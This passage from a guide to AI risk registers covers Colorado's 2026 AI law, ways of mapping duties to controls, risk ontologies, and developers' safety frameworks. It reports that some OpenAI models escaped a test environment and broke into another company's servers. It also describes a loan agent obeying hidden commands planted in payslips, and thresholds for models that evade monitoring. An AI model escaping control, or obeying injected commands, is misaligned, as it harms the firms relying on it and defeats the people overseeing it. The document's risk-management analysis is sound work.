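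Colorado repealed its AI Act before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, and a narrower replacement became law on 14 May, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that the sponsor of both laws called the first one "pretty aggressive".

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions, including those on loans. From 1 January 2027, developers must give deployers information about a system's uses, training data and limitations. Deployers must notify people before they use the technology, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and keep records for at least three years. If a person asks for human review of an adverse outcome, the deployer must offer it as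 far as is commercially reasonable.

Enforcement of Colorado's law may start later. The state adopted implementing rules on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The AI company xAI has sued over the law and has 28 days from that date to file a motion asking a federal court to block it. A court order prevents the state's attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

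### Types of link

A 1 in the duty-control table shows that a duty and a control are linked, but not how well they match. NIST IR 8477, a 2024 report on mapping between laws, standards and frameworks, uses more precise labels from set theory: equal, subset, superset, overlapping and no relationship.

Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is a good example because it has separate elements. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the system's output. If the lender opened a branch in Denver, its review process could relate to this duty in four ways.

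| Control compared with the duty | What the lender's review includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The five elements and nothing else | Covers the duty |
| Superset | The five elements, plus a second reviewer for large loans | Covers the duty and goes further |
| Subset | Authority and training only | Three elements missing |
| Overlap | Authority, training and a second reviewer | Three elements missing, one extra |

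The lender must record the direction of a link as well as its type. If the control is a subset of the duty, it meets only part of the duty, but if the duty is a subset of the control, the control covers all of it. NIST IR 8477 also asks mappers to state whether each comparison is based on wording, meaning or effect. The lender's manual and Colorado's statute might both use the words "human review", but comparing the wording alone would not show whether a reviewer has only two minutes per case.

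These labels work best for comparing two texts. NIST IR 8477 has a separate "supports" relation for an action that helps to fulfil a duty. A mapper can mark the action as integral to the duty or as one example of how to fulfil it. Many links in the Unified Control Framework are probably examples, since Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that each requirement likely has several valid solutions and that they specify only one. A firm without the listed control may therefore still comply.

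Other mappings use a looser label, "close match", from SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for linking vocabularies. In SKOS, if A is an exact match for B and B for C, software may conclude that A is an exact match for C. The standard does not allow this inference for close matches, because small differences accumulate. For example, if six provisions have ten elements each, and each provision differs from the one before it in two elements, neighbours share eight elements and most people would call them close. But the first and third may share only six, and the first and sixth may share none.

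Broad controls make it easy to link separate duties by accident. The Unified Control Framework links Colorado's original right to appeal a decision to a control on "user rights and recourse", which also covers feedback and error reports. Suppose a lender links the same control to a duty to run a complaints desk. Software that follows both links would treat the desk and the appeal as related, and someone might conclude that the desk satisfies the right to appeal, even if its staff cannot change a decision.

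Subset links are safer to combine, provided they all run in the same direction. If the lender's control includes everything in an industry standard, and the standard includes everything in the duty, then the control includes everything in the duty. Two overlaps in a row don't show how the first and last items relate, so a person has to compare them directly.

### AIRO, VAIR and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

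A spreadsheet can handle a few duties and risks, but when there are hundreds of duties, or when firms exchange registers, software needs terms with fixed meanings. An ontology provides these terms in a formal list of concepts and the permitted relations between them.

Golpayegani and colleagues developed the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) for the EU AI Act. It has 56 classes and 61 kinds of relation between them. One half describes an AI system, including its purpose, its provider and the people subject to it. The other half describes how a risk source can lead to a risk, a consequence and an impact. A relation called "hasRisk" joins the two halves.

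A control in AIRO can act on any part of this chain. For R2, document screening would act on the source and payout approval would act on the consequence. AIRO also separates a consequence, the direct outcome, from an impact on people or the environment. In R1, the wrong refusal would be a consequence, and the impact might be that the applicant cannot buy the car she needs to get to work.

The companion Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) has 402 terms. They include 118 purposes, 44 risk sources and 20 controls, but only four consequences and five impacts. The lender would find plenty of terms for what its agent does, but would have to write its own for most of the harms.

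Neither vocabulary gives the lender a complete link from duty to control. In one worked example, the file for a fictional exam-monitoring system records that the whole system complies with the GDPR, a claim too broad to check. Golpayegani and colleagues mention the Trustworthy AI Requirements Ontology, which treats each requirement as a separate item and can link it to the standards that might satisfy it. The lender could combine the two. AIRO also doesn't cover the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the lender would need other terms for its supplier's duties.

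A W3C community group maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which it originally built mainly around the GDPR. The vocabulary now includes concepts from AIRO and VAIR. To cover AI, the group added one extension for the AI Act and one for AI in general, and expanded its existing extensions for technology and risk. This would help with R3, because the lender could describe its duties under the GDPR and the AI Act in the same terms.

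For the evaluation, the team described three systems in the new terms: the fictional exam monitor, VioGén and the facial recognition check that Uber used on its drivers. It then used software tools to check the two vocabularies for logical contradictions and common design errors, and to assess how easily others could find and reuse them. The team also analysed 121 works that cited its earlier papers. Of the 63 that cited AIRO, 22 reused it, and of the 58 that cited VAIR, 8 reused it. IBM's researchers were among those who reused AIRO. So far, only two studies have reused AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary.

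These results show that the vocabularies are well formed and that other people find them useful. But Golpayegani and colleagues chose the three examples themselves and acknowledge that they did not use a comprehensive set of real cases. The lender would also want to know whether two analysts would describe the same loan agent the same way, and whether a search of their descriptions would return the right duties. Checking for logical contradictions cannot settle either question, because a consistent description can still be wrong.

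### IBM's AI Atlas Nexus

AIRO and VAIR offer a common language for writing registers. IBM's AI Atlas Nexus, also known as Risk Atlas Nexus, instead connects existing lists. Its knowledge graph, a network of linked items, includes the MIT, NIST and AIR 2024 schemes, among others. According to IBM's *Concepts*, it also includes Credo's Unified Control Framework.

A user describes an intended use of AI in ordinary language, and a language model selects the relevant risks. The graph links those risks to their counterparts in other lists and to possible mitigations. Some mitigations are detectors, programs that run alongside an AI system and look for problems such as prompt injection. Others are recommended actions that Bagehorn and colleagues took from NIST's risk management framework for AI. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Risk Atlas Nexus* that firms turn these recommendations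 into business controls.

The tool stores its links between taxonomies in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM). This format has fields for the two linked items, their relation, the justification for the link and the mapper's confidence in it. The lender should also record justification and confidence, even if it uses only a spreadsheet. Otherwise, someone who inherits the register cannot tell a lawyer's considered judgement from an unchecked suggestion.

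AI Atlas Nexus has less published evidence behind it than AIRO. Bagehorn and colleagues report that many of IBM's customers have used the underlying list of risks. But neither the main text of their paper nor the abstract by Vejsbjerg and colleagues gives figures on how often the model selects the right risks or how many of the links between lists are correct. Use by customers is weak evidence of accuracy, since a customer is unlikely to notice a risk that the tool left out.

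### When a law changes

Links are most useful when a law changes. If the register has a version and a source for every duty, the lender can follow an amendment through it in four steps:

1. Find every duty record that cites the amended article.
2. Follow the links from those duties to controls.
3. Follow the links from those controls to risks.
4. Send the list to the owners of the controls and risks, with the old and new text.

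One example is the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The lender searches the register for the human oversight article and finds the review of refusals, which is linked to R1 and the head of retail credit. She learns that the start date has moved and that no one should change the control without asking her. The lender updates the date in the duty record but keeps R1's likelihood and severity the same, because the postponement does not affect how often the agent makes mistakes.

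Suppose reviewers overturn 40 wrong refusals a month. If software lowered the score of R1 because the duty had been postponed, a manager might decide that the review was no longer worth its cost and end it. Over the 16 months of the delay, 640 more people would go without loans they should have had, while the register showed an improvement. The postponement may reduce the lender's own expected losses from fines, but the lender records those separately from the harm to applicants.

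As a harder test, the table traces how the repeal of Colorado's 2024 Act affects the ten controls that Eisenberg and colleagues had linked to the Act.

| Controls in the framework | Duty in the 2024 Act | Counterpart in the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Performance testing; fairness testing; risk management system | Risk management programme | None |
| Societal impact assessment | Impact assessment | None |
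| Fairness monitoring | Review for discrimination | None |
| General incident response | Disclosure of discrimination | None |
| Disclosure of AI use | Notice to consumers | Notice before use; explanation after an adverse outcome |
| User rights and recourse | Appeal | Human review on request |
| Documentation sharing | Information for deployers; public statements | Information for deployers; notice of important updates |
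| Risk reporting | Disclosure of discrimination risks | Known risks and limitations |

Six of the ten controls, including both fairness controls, lose their link to Colorado law but still act on the same risks. A firm that automatically dropped every control without a legal link would stop testing for discrimination but keep its notices and paperwork. Jones Walker likewise advises companies that built testing programmes for the old Act to keep them because they remain good practice, although they no longer bring a benefit under the statute.

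The four surviving links also need attention. For example, National Law Review reports that a firm that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable must now support its decision with specific evidence. The control's configuration therefore has to change, even though its name stays the same.

The four-step search cannot find new duties, such as the requirement to keep records for three years, because nobody has linked them to anything yet. When a law changes, someone therefore has to run the search and also read the whole new text and compare it with the list of duties.

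Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024. The main concepts hardly changed, but the detailed lists kept changing, so the team moved the lists out of AIRO into VAIR, where it could revise them without changing the main concepts. It also kept some purposes in VAIR after the legislature had removed them from the Act's high-risk list. A lender that finds a term in VAIR should not assume that the current law still includes it.

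### Checking automated links

Software can propose links much faster than lawyers can. Eisenberg and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to group similar risks and later to look for gaps in their links between controls and risks, and human experts reviewed the results. A model that helps create links and then checks them may miss the same thing both times. The lender should use a different method for at least one of these steps.

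Suppose the lender asks a language model to compare each of the AI Act's 87 requirements with each of 42 controls, and 150 of the 3,654 pairs are true links.

| | True link | No true link |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposes a link | 120 | 40 |
| Model leaves the pair blank | 30 | 3,464 |

The lender should judge the model by its precision and recall, not its overall accuracy. The model is right about 3,584 of the 3,654 pairs (98%), but a model that proposed no links would be right about 96%. Precision is the share of proposed links that are true (120 ÷ 160 = 75%), and recall is the share of true links that the model proposes (120 ÷ 150 = 80%).

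A false link between a duty and a control makes the duty appear relevant to every risk the control acts on, which is about four on average in the Unified Control Framework. The lender can check precision by having a lawyer read the 160 proposed links. Recall is harder to check because the missing links are scattered among 3,494 blank pairs. A random sample of 200 blank pairs would contain fewer than two missing links on average and would have an 18% chance of containing none.

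A better method is to choose ten requirements at random and have a lawyer compare each with all 42 controls. This takes 420 comparisons and should turn up about 17 true links, enough for a rough estimate of recall. The lawyer should work without seeing the model's answers, to avoid automation bias. A second lawyer can repeat some of the comparisons to show how many disagreements come from unclear law.

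Simple rules can catch other errors without a language model. Software can reject any link to a repealed article, to a duty that falls on someone other than the lender, or to a control the lender no longer runs. In July 2026, the rule against repealed articles would have flagged every link to Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the Omnibus had just deleted.

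## Mapping developers' safety commitments

The supplier of the lender's model has published promises about how it will test, guard and release what it builds. The lender should record these promises because they may bear on R2 and R4. A developer writes the trigger for its own commitment, judges whether a model has met it, and can change the text, whereas a legislature writes the duties already in the register and a regulator or court decides whether a firm has breached them.

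OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement at two levels, High and Critical, and a model at the High level needs safeguards before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. By 1 September, after more tests, it had decided that Astra did meet the Critical level, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI made both judgements itself. It tightened security while it was still unsure, but another developer with the same results might have waited for proof.

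Developers accept some limits on this freedom. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's framework for catastrophic risks. The board must approve any change to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. These arrangements help the public notice a breach or a change to the policy, but don't give it the power to stop either.

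A developer can also relax a promise that it has failed to keep. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic believed the short deadline had led to rushed and poorer tests. That reason is plausible, and the company deserves credit for publishing the lapse, but a bank that missed a legal deadline for filing a report could not extend the deadline itself.

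### A record for each commitment

A developer can change its mind about a safety commitment, but the record for a legal duty has no field for such a change. A commitment therefore needs its own record, with seven fields. The example below uses one promise from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Field | Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
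| Trigger capability | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one |
| Promised safeguard | Anthropic requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays development and deployment as needed |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
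| Exceptions | The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Evidence | A public Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions |
| Legal force | Voluntary |

The evidence field should show who has checked the evidence. Anthropic promises a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. For other reports, it says only that it will work towards an outside review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one.

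Another field could record how firm each commitment is, because one document can contain promises, goals and advice. A table in Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at level SL4, a high grade on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For itself, it promises to complete ambitious security research projects, but not to reach that level. Someone who copied the wrong column into a register would credit the company with a safeguard it has expressly declined to guarantee. Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments.

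The rule that keeps permissions worded with "may" out of a list of legal duties would also exclude much of the developers' frameworks. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, the company says that it "may" seek the views of outside experts. Other sentences use "will" but give the developer an alternative. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it undertakes either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy departures, so it could drop the safeguard and still meet the commitment if it reported the change.

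### Triggers by hazard

OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach to severe risks. The Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI complies with the law in California and the European Union, and it sorts capabilities into three tiers, the third being the most dangerous. The table compares these tiers with the thresholds in Anthropic's policy.

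| Hazard | Trigger at Anthropic | Trigger at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Tier 2: it gives such people meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| New chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Tier 3: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without people |
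| Cyber attacks | None in the policy's table | Tier 2: it automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Tier 3: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
| Loss of control | People rely heavily on systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for acting alone and deceiving | Tier 2: it reliably evades detection under many kinds of test. Tier 3: monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping control |
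| Automated AI research | It can replace the company's whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Part of loss of control here, but a separate category in the Preparedness Framework |
| Manipulation of people | None in the policy's table | A named risk without tiers |

Two triggers in the same row are rarely equivalent. Suppose a model lets a leading biologist design a pathogen that she could not have designed alone, but would not help a team without such an expert. It would reach OpenAI's third tier but might not cross Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which concerns models that can replace the specialist. The label for this link is therefore "overlapping". If a register marked the two triggers as equivalent, readers might wrongly infer one company's safeguards from the other's test results.

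A company may act on a hazard even where its cell is blank. Anthropic's policy table has no threshold for cyber attacks, yet *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian news report, says the company restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small number of trusted organisations. The lender can record such a restriction as a current practice, but without a published trigger, an outsider cannot predict whether the company will restrict its next model.

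OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk but considers it better handled by monitoring after release than by tests before it. That may well be right for risks such as influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model over weeks. Under this approach, however, no manipulation test result obliges OpenAI to act before release, so the register should state that the entry has no measurable trigger. OpenAI also describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

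Google revised its framework in September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports that Google added "tracked" tiers below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and raised security to level 2+ for three types of dangerous capability. A register should list a tracked tier and the red line above it as separate triggers, since a model can reach the tier without reaching the red line.

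### When Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has had nine versions since 2023, and the promise to hold back a dangerous model has changed more than any other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, explains that the first version included a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 2.2 (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but version 3.0 replaced that commitment.

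| Version | Effective | Promise about holding a model back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Neither train nor deploy without adequate safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only in certain cases, which depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, with a clearer statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
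| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, with a new definition of the capability that triggers a delay |

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moves, and the careful one could no longer do leading safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them.

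The problem with this argument is that every developer can use it. If each waits for proof that the others are safe or far behind, none has to stop while the race is close, when a pause would hurt a developer most and might matter most. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its conditions holds. To make the argument harder to abuse, the policy requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve a Risk Report if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This is a real check on the chief executive, but the developer still decides whether to stop.

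Suppose the lender had used this company's model and written "supplier will pause if the model is unsafe" beside R4 in 2025. In February 2026, it should have closed that record, kept the old text with its dates, and opened a new record stating the conditions. R4's likelihood would have stayed the same that day, but the lender should have stopped relying on the old pledge for future models.

A trigger can also change while its name stays nearly the same. In 2025, Anthropic had one threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for AI that dramatically sped up progress. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it called AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. The current table has a single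 threshold for automated research, which is met if a model can replace the company's entire research staff or if the pace of progress doubles.

Anthropic has since revised the second of those conditions twice. The wording in version 3.0 could have meant either that researchers became twice as productive or that AI capabilities advanced twice as fast. Version 3.1 settled on the latter. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall increase is ninefold, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI tools would double the pace but a chip shortage halves it again, so the pace stays the same. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it sees a good argument that the trend would continue rather than accelerate. A doubling that the company expects does count, so someone at Anthropic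 would have to forecast when the shortage will end.

### OpenAI since August 2026

OpenAI has changed its practices faster than its published framework. In July 2026, some of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes OpenAI's response. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring. When the new system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

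In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version. By late November it did not appear to have published one, which leaves version 2, from April 2025, as the latest. The old levels were still in use on 5 November, when OpenAI rated a new model for security work as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

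On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out further rules that require a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. The company considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

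A customer that recorded only the framework would miss all of this, and one that merged the posts into the record for version 2 would attribute rules to version 2 that it does not contain. Each post should have its own dated record with the status "stated practice", because a statement about what the company does now is weaker than a promise about what it will do. OpenAI also leaves room for discretion in the reviews by saying that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions at each stage.

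### Who owns a developer's risk

Campos and colleagues recommend that a developer make a senior manager responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer should advise and challenge those managers but own no risks, since someone who makes a decision is badly placed to criticise it. By that standard, the lender's chief risk officer should not own R5.

Anthropic names one role, the Responsible Scaling Officer, for its whole policy. The officer oversees implementation, interprets unclear passages, and approves development and deployment decisions. This makes it clear whom to ask, but it combines the two functions that Campos and colleagues would separate. To compensate, staff can report possible breaches to at least one executive who is not subordinate to the officer, and a board member must also receive the report if it concerns the officer's own conduct.

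OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for legal compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. The company names don't show who decides that a model is too dangerous. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. A customer whose risk register lists that team as an owner should ask OpenAI for a named role and the date on which the company last confirmed it.

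### Thresholds in pairs

Campos and colleagues would remove much of the discretion by pairing each threshold for a risk indicator, such as a test score, with a threshold for how well the safeguards must work. For each risk, the developer's register would hold:

- the owner
- the risk level before and after safeguards, for the developer's riskiest model
- the risk indicators and their current values
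- the controls, their status and their indicators
- the control level that each risk level requires, with the residual risk to expect
- a plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources

The fifth item is missing from the lender's register and from most published frameworks. It depends on a third number, the risk tolerance, which is the most risk the developer will accept. Any two of the three numbers determine the other one.

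Suppose the lender's supplier will accept at most a 2% chance a year that an agent built on its model makes an unauthorised payment of more than €1m. Its experts believe that once a model can complete 40% of a set of difficult office tasks alone, there is a 10% chance a year that an agent attempts such a payment. For simplicity, assume no more than one attempt in a year. The required control level is then

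share of attempts that the monitor must block = 1 − tolerated risk ÷ risk without the monitor

which gives 1 − 2% ÷ 10% = 80%. The pair of thresholds is therefore: if the model completes 40% of the tasks, the monitor must block at least 80% of attempts in tests.

A stronger model completes 60% of the tasks, and the experts raise the chance of an attempt to 20%. The monitor must now block 90% of attempts. If the best available monitor blocks only 85%, the remaining risk is 20% × 15% = 3%, which exceeds the tolerance. Campos and colleagues say the supplier should then stop development until its controls improve. They add that few safeguards are available against the gravest risks, so a developer can often stay within its tolerance only by limiting the model's capabilities.

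An outsider could check such a pair without knowing how the developer reasons, and the developer could not quietly lower the standard after a bad result. The 10% is the less certain figure. Campos and colleagues suggest that experts estimate how success on particular tasks changes the chance of real harm, but they acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with today's methods. The 80% is also uncertain, since a monitor may do worse against real fraudsters than in tests.

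Anthropic, by contrast, has moved away from specifying controls in advance. Earlier versions of its policy listed controls for future models, which it now considers too rigid, and the current version asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Experience gives this view some support. An early version required tests with a sixfold safety margin in computing power, and the company later found that it could not predict such margins with confidence. But Anthropic also notes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Experts can disagree about whether the same argument is strong enough, which makes a weak argument harder to correct in public than a wrong number.

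Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as in aviation, where the American authority allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until that happens, they want developers to consult the public, publish a figure and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The supplier chose its 2% without input from the people who would lose the money.

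### How a promise gains legal force

According to GovAI, developers' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws now give some of the commitments in the frameworks legal weight.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, much of which they write themselves, and to follow it. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

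The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Companies that do not sign it must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also search for others by considering how their models could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

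| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in scope | Catastrophic risk: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage | Systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any others that the company finds |
| OpenAI's document | Frontier Governance Framework | A public summary in the same document |
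| Company responsible at OpenAI | OpenAI OpCo LLC | OpenAI Ireland Limited |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines by the European Commission, since August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyber attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

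OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the EU and the California legal concepts, which is convenient for the company but can mislead someone mapping the document. Voter manipulation is on the EU's list but falls outside California's three kinds of conduct, so that entry needs a link only to the Code. OpenAI's summary of California's threshold mentions more than 50 deaths, but the statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", so its definition may be wide enough to cover injuries, but the lender should copy the threshold from the law. OpenAI's current list contains only the Code's four specified risks, so the open search has not yet added a category.

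The framework also sets deadlines for some vague duties. OpenAI will reassess the document at least every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether to update the safety report that the Code requires. It sees no need for an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. A customer still using the older model could then find that the newest report describes a different one.

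Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company addresses SB 53's definition of the term in separate compliance documents. A statement in the policy therefore does not become legally binding under SB 53 just because the law applies to Anthropic. The register's legal-force field should cite the document Anthropic published to comply with the law.

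Donald Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the White House accord of September 2026, which *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The president's signature doesn't make the accord law, so a customer should list it as voluntary in a risk register and wait to see whether an auditor publishes anything. Few governments are well placed to check such promises. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker in verification and compliance than in institutions.

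### What the supplier's promises do for R2 and R4

Suppose the lender's supplier has made the same public statements as OpenAI. Most of them concern harm on a far larger scale than a loan fraud. The lender estimates a loss of €2.1m for R2, and the property threshold in SB 53 is several hundred times higher. Encryption that stops a thief from copying the model does not protect against white text on a payslip. But three of the statements are relevant to the lender's entries.

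| Supplier's statement | Possible benefit | What remains for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| It monitors its models in most internal and external settings | R2 and R4: it may notice an agent that misuses its access | Find out whether "most" includes the loan agent, and decide which payouts count as authorised |
| It trains models to avoid unauthorised actions | R4: the agent may be less likely to exceed its permissions | Set the permissions and enforce them in software |
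| It wants models to follow what users and developers intend | R2 and R4: the agent may ignore a command that nobody at the lender gave | Test the agent with hidden commands |

The third statement resembles OpenAI's revised Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the revised text, but OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect it. The register should therefore treat it as a goal.

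The lender can check such a statement by testing the model. When it estimated the likelihood of R2 at 21%, it assumed that the agent obeys half of the hidden commands that get past the screening. Suppose a new version of the model arrives, the lender uploads 200 doctored payslips to a copy of its system, and the agent obeys the commands in 50 of them. The rate falls to 25%, and the likelihood of R2 to 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.25 = 10.5%. The lender needs this test to justify the new figure because the supplier did not test the lender's prompts, tools and files.

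The lender's own duties remain even if the supplier keeps its promise perfectly. The lender is probably the provider of the loan system, so it will bear the AI Act's duties on cybersecurity and human oversight once they apply. The supplier's duties under SB 53 or the Code concern its model and are owed to the authorities that enforce them. Much of the risk also arises from things only the lender controls, such as which files the agent can open and whether an employee sees the payslip before approving a payout. In the register, a commitment can therefore have a "supports" link to one of the lender's controls, but it should never change a duty's compliance status to "met".

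A contract can give the lender more than a public promise does. The lender can use the written agreement that the AI Act will require between provider and model supplier to ask for advance notice of model updates, results from tests with hidden commands, and quick warning if the supplier weakens a safeguard the lender relies on. The lender can claim against the supplier if it breaks those terms, though a regulator would still hold the lender to its own duties. If the supplier refuses to share the test results, the lender should write "not seen" in the evidence field and leave R2 at 21% until it runs its own test.

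## Measuring which risks the rules cover

The lender links its entries to rules one clause at a time. Several research teams have instead sorted whole collections of laws and policies by the AI risks they address, to see how many rules cover each risk. The lender could use their results to decide where to look for duties it has missed, provided it knows what each study counted.

### AIR 2024

An early study of this kind was *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers from Stanford University, the company Virtue AI and several other institutions. They read, line by line, eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. They noted every risk named in the texts, merged those that differed only in wording, and arranged them in four levels, from four broad categories down to 314 detailed ones.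 They did this without language models to avoid errors from invented content.

Many of the 314 categories are variants of the same dangers. Sixty pair a type of discriminatory activity with one of 20 protected characteristics, such as age or religion, and another 72 pair a type of privacy violation with a type of sensitive data. These combinations make up 42% of the list, so its length depends heavily on how the team chose to count.

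The team compared governments at a coarser level of the taxonomy, which has 45 categories. The EU and Chinese texts each covered 23 of these, and the American text covered 20. The paper says that all three governments shared seven categories but lists ten, including automated decision-making, privacy violations and discrimination. Every company policy addressed privacy violations and harassment. None addressed harm to workers, although the American text did. The policies also agreed less on details. The taxonomy distinguishes 11 forms of harassment, and no company's policy named more than six.

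For the companies, the team studied acceptable-use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, and left out developers' safety frameworks. A company therefore counts as covering harassment if its policy forbids it, whether or not the company does anything to stop it. The definition of coverage also affects the EU figure, which falls from 23 to seven if one counts only the risks for which the AI Act sets mandatory requirements. The larger figure includes the GDPR and the Act's non-binding recitals.

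The comparison is now mostly of historical interest. The team finished it before the AI Act entered into force, and President Trump revoked the American text, an October 2023 executive order, in January 2025.

### The MIT and Georgetown map

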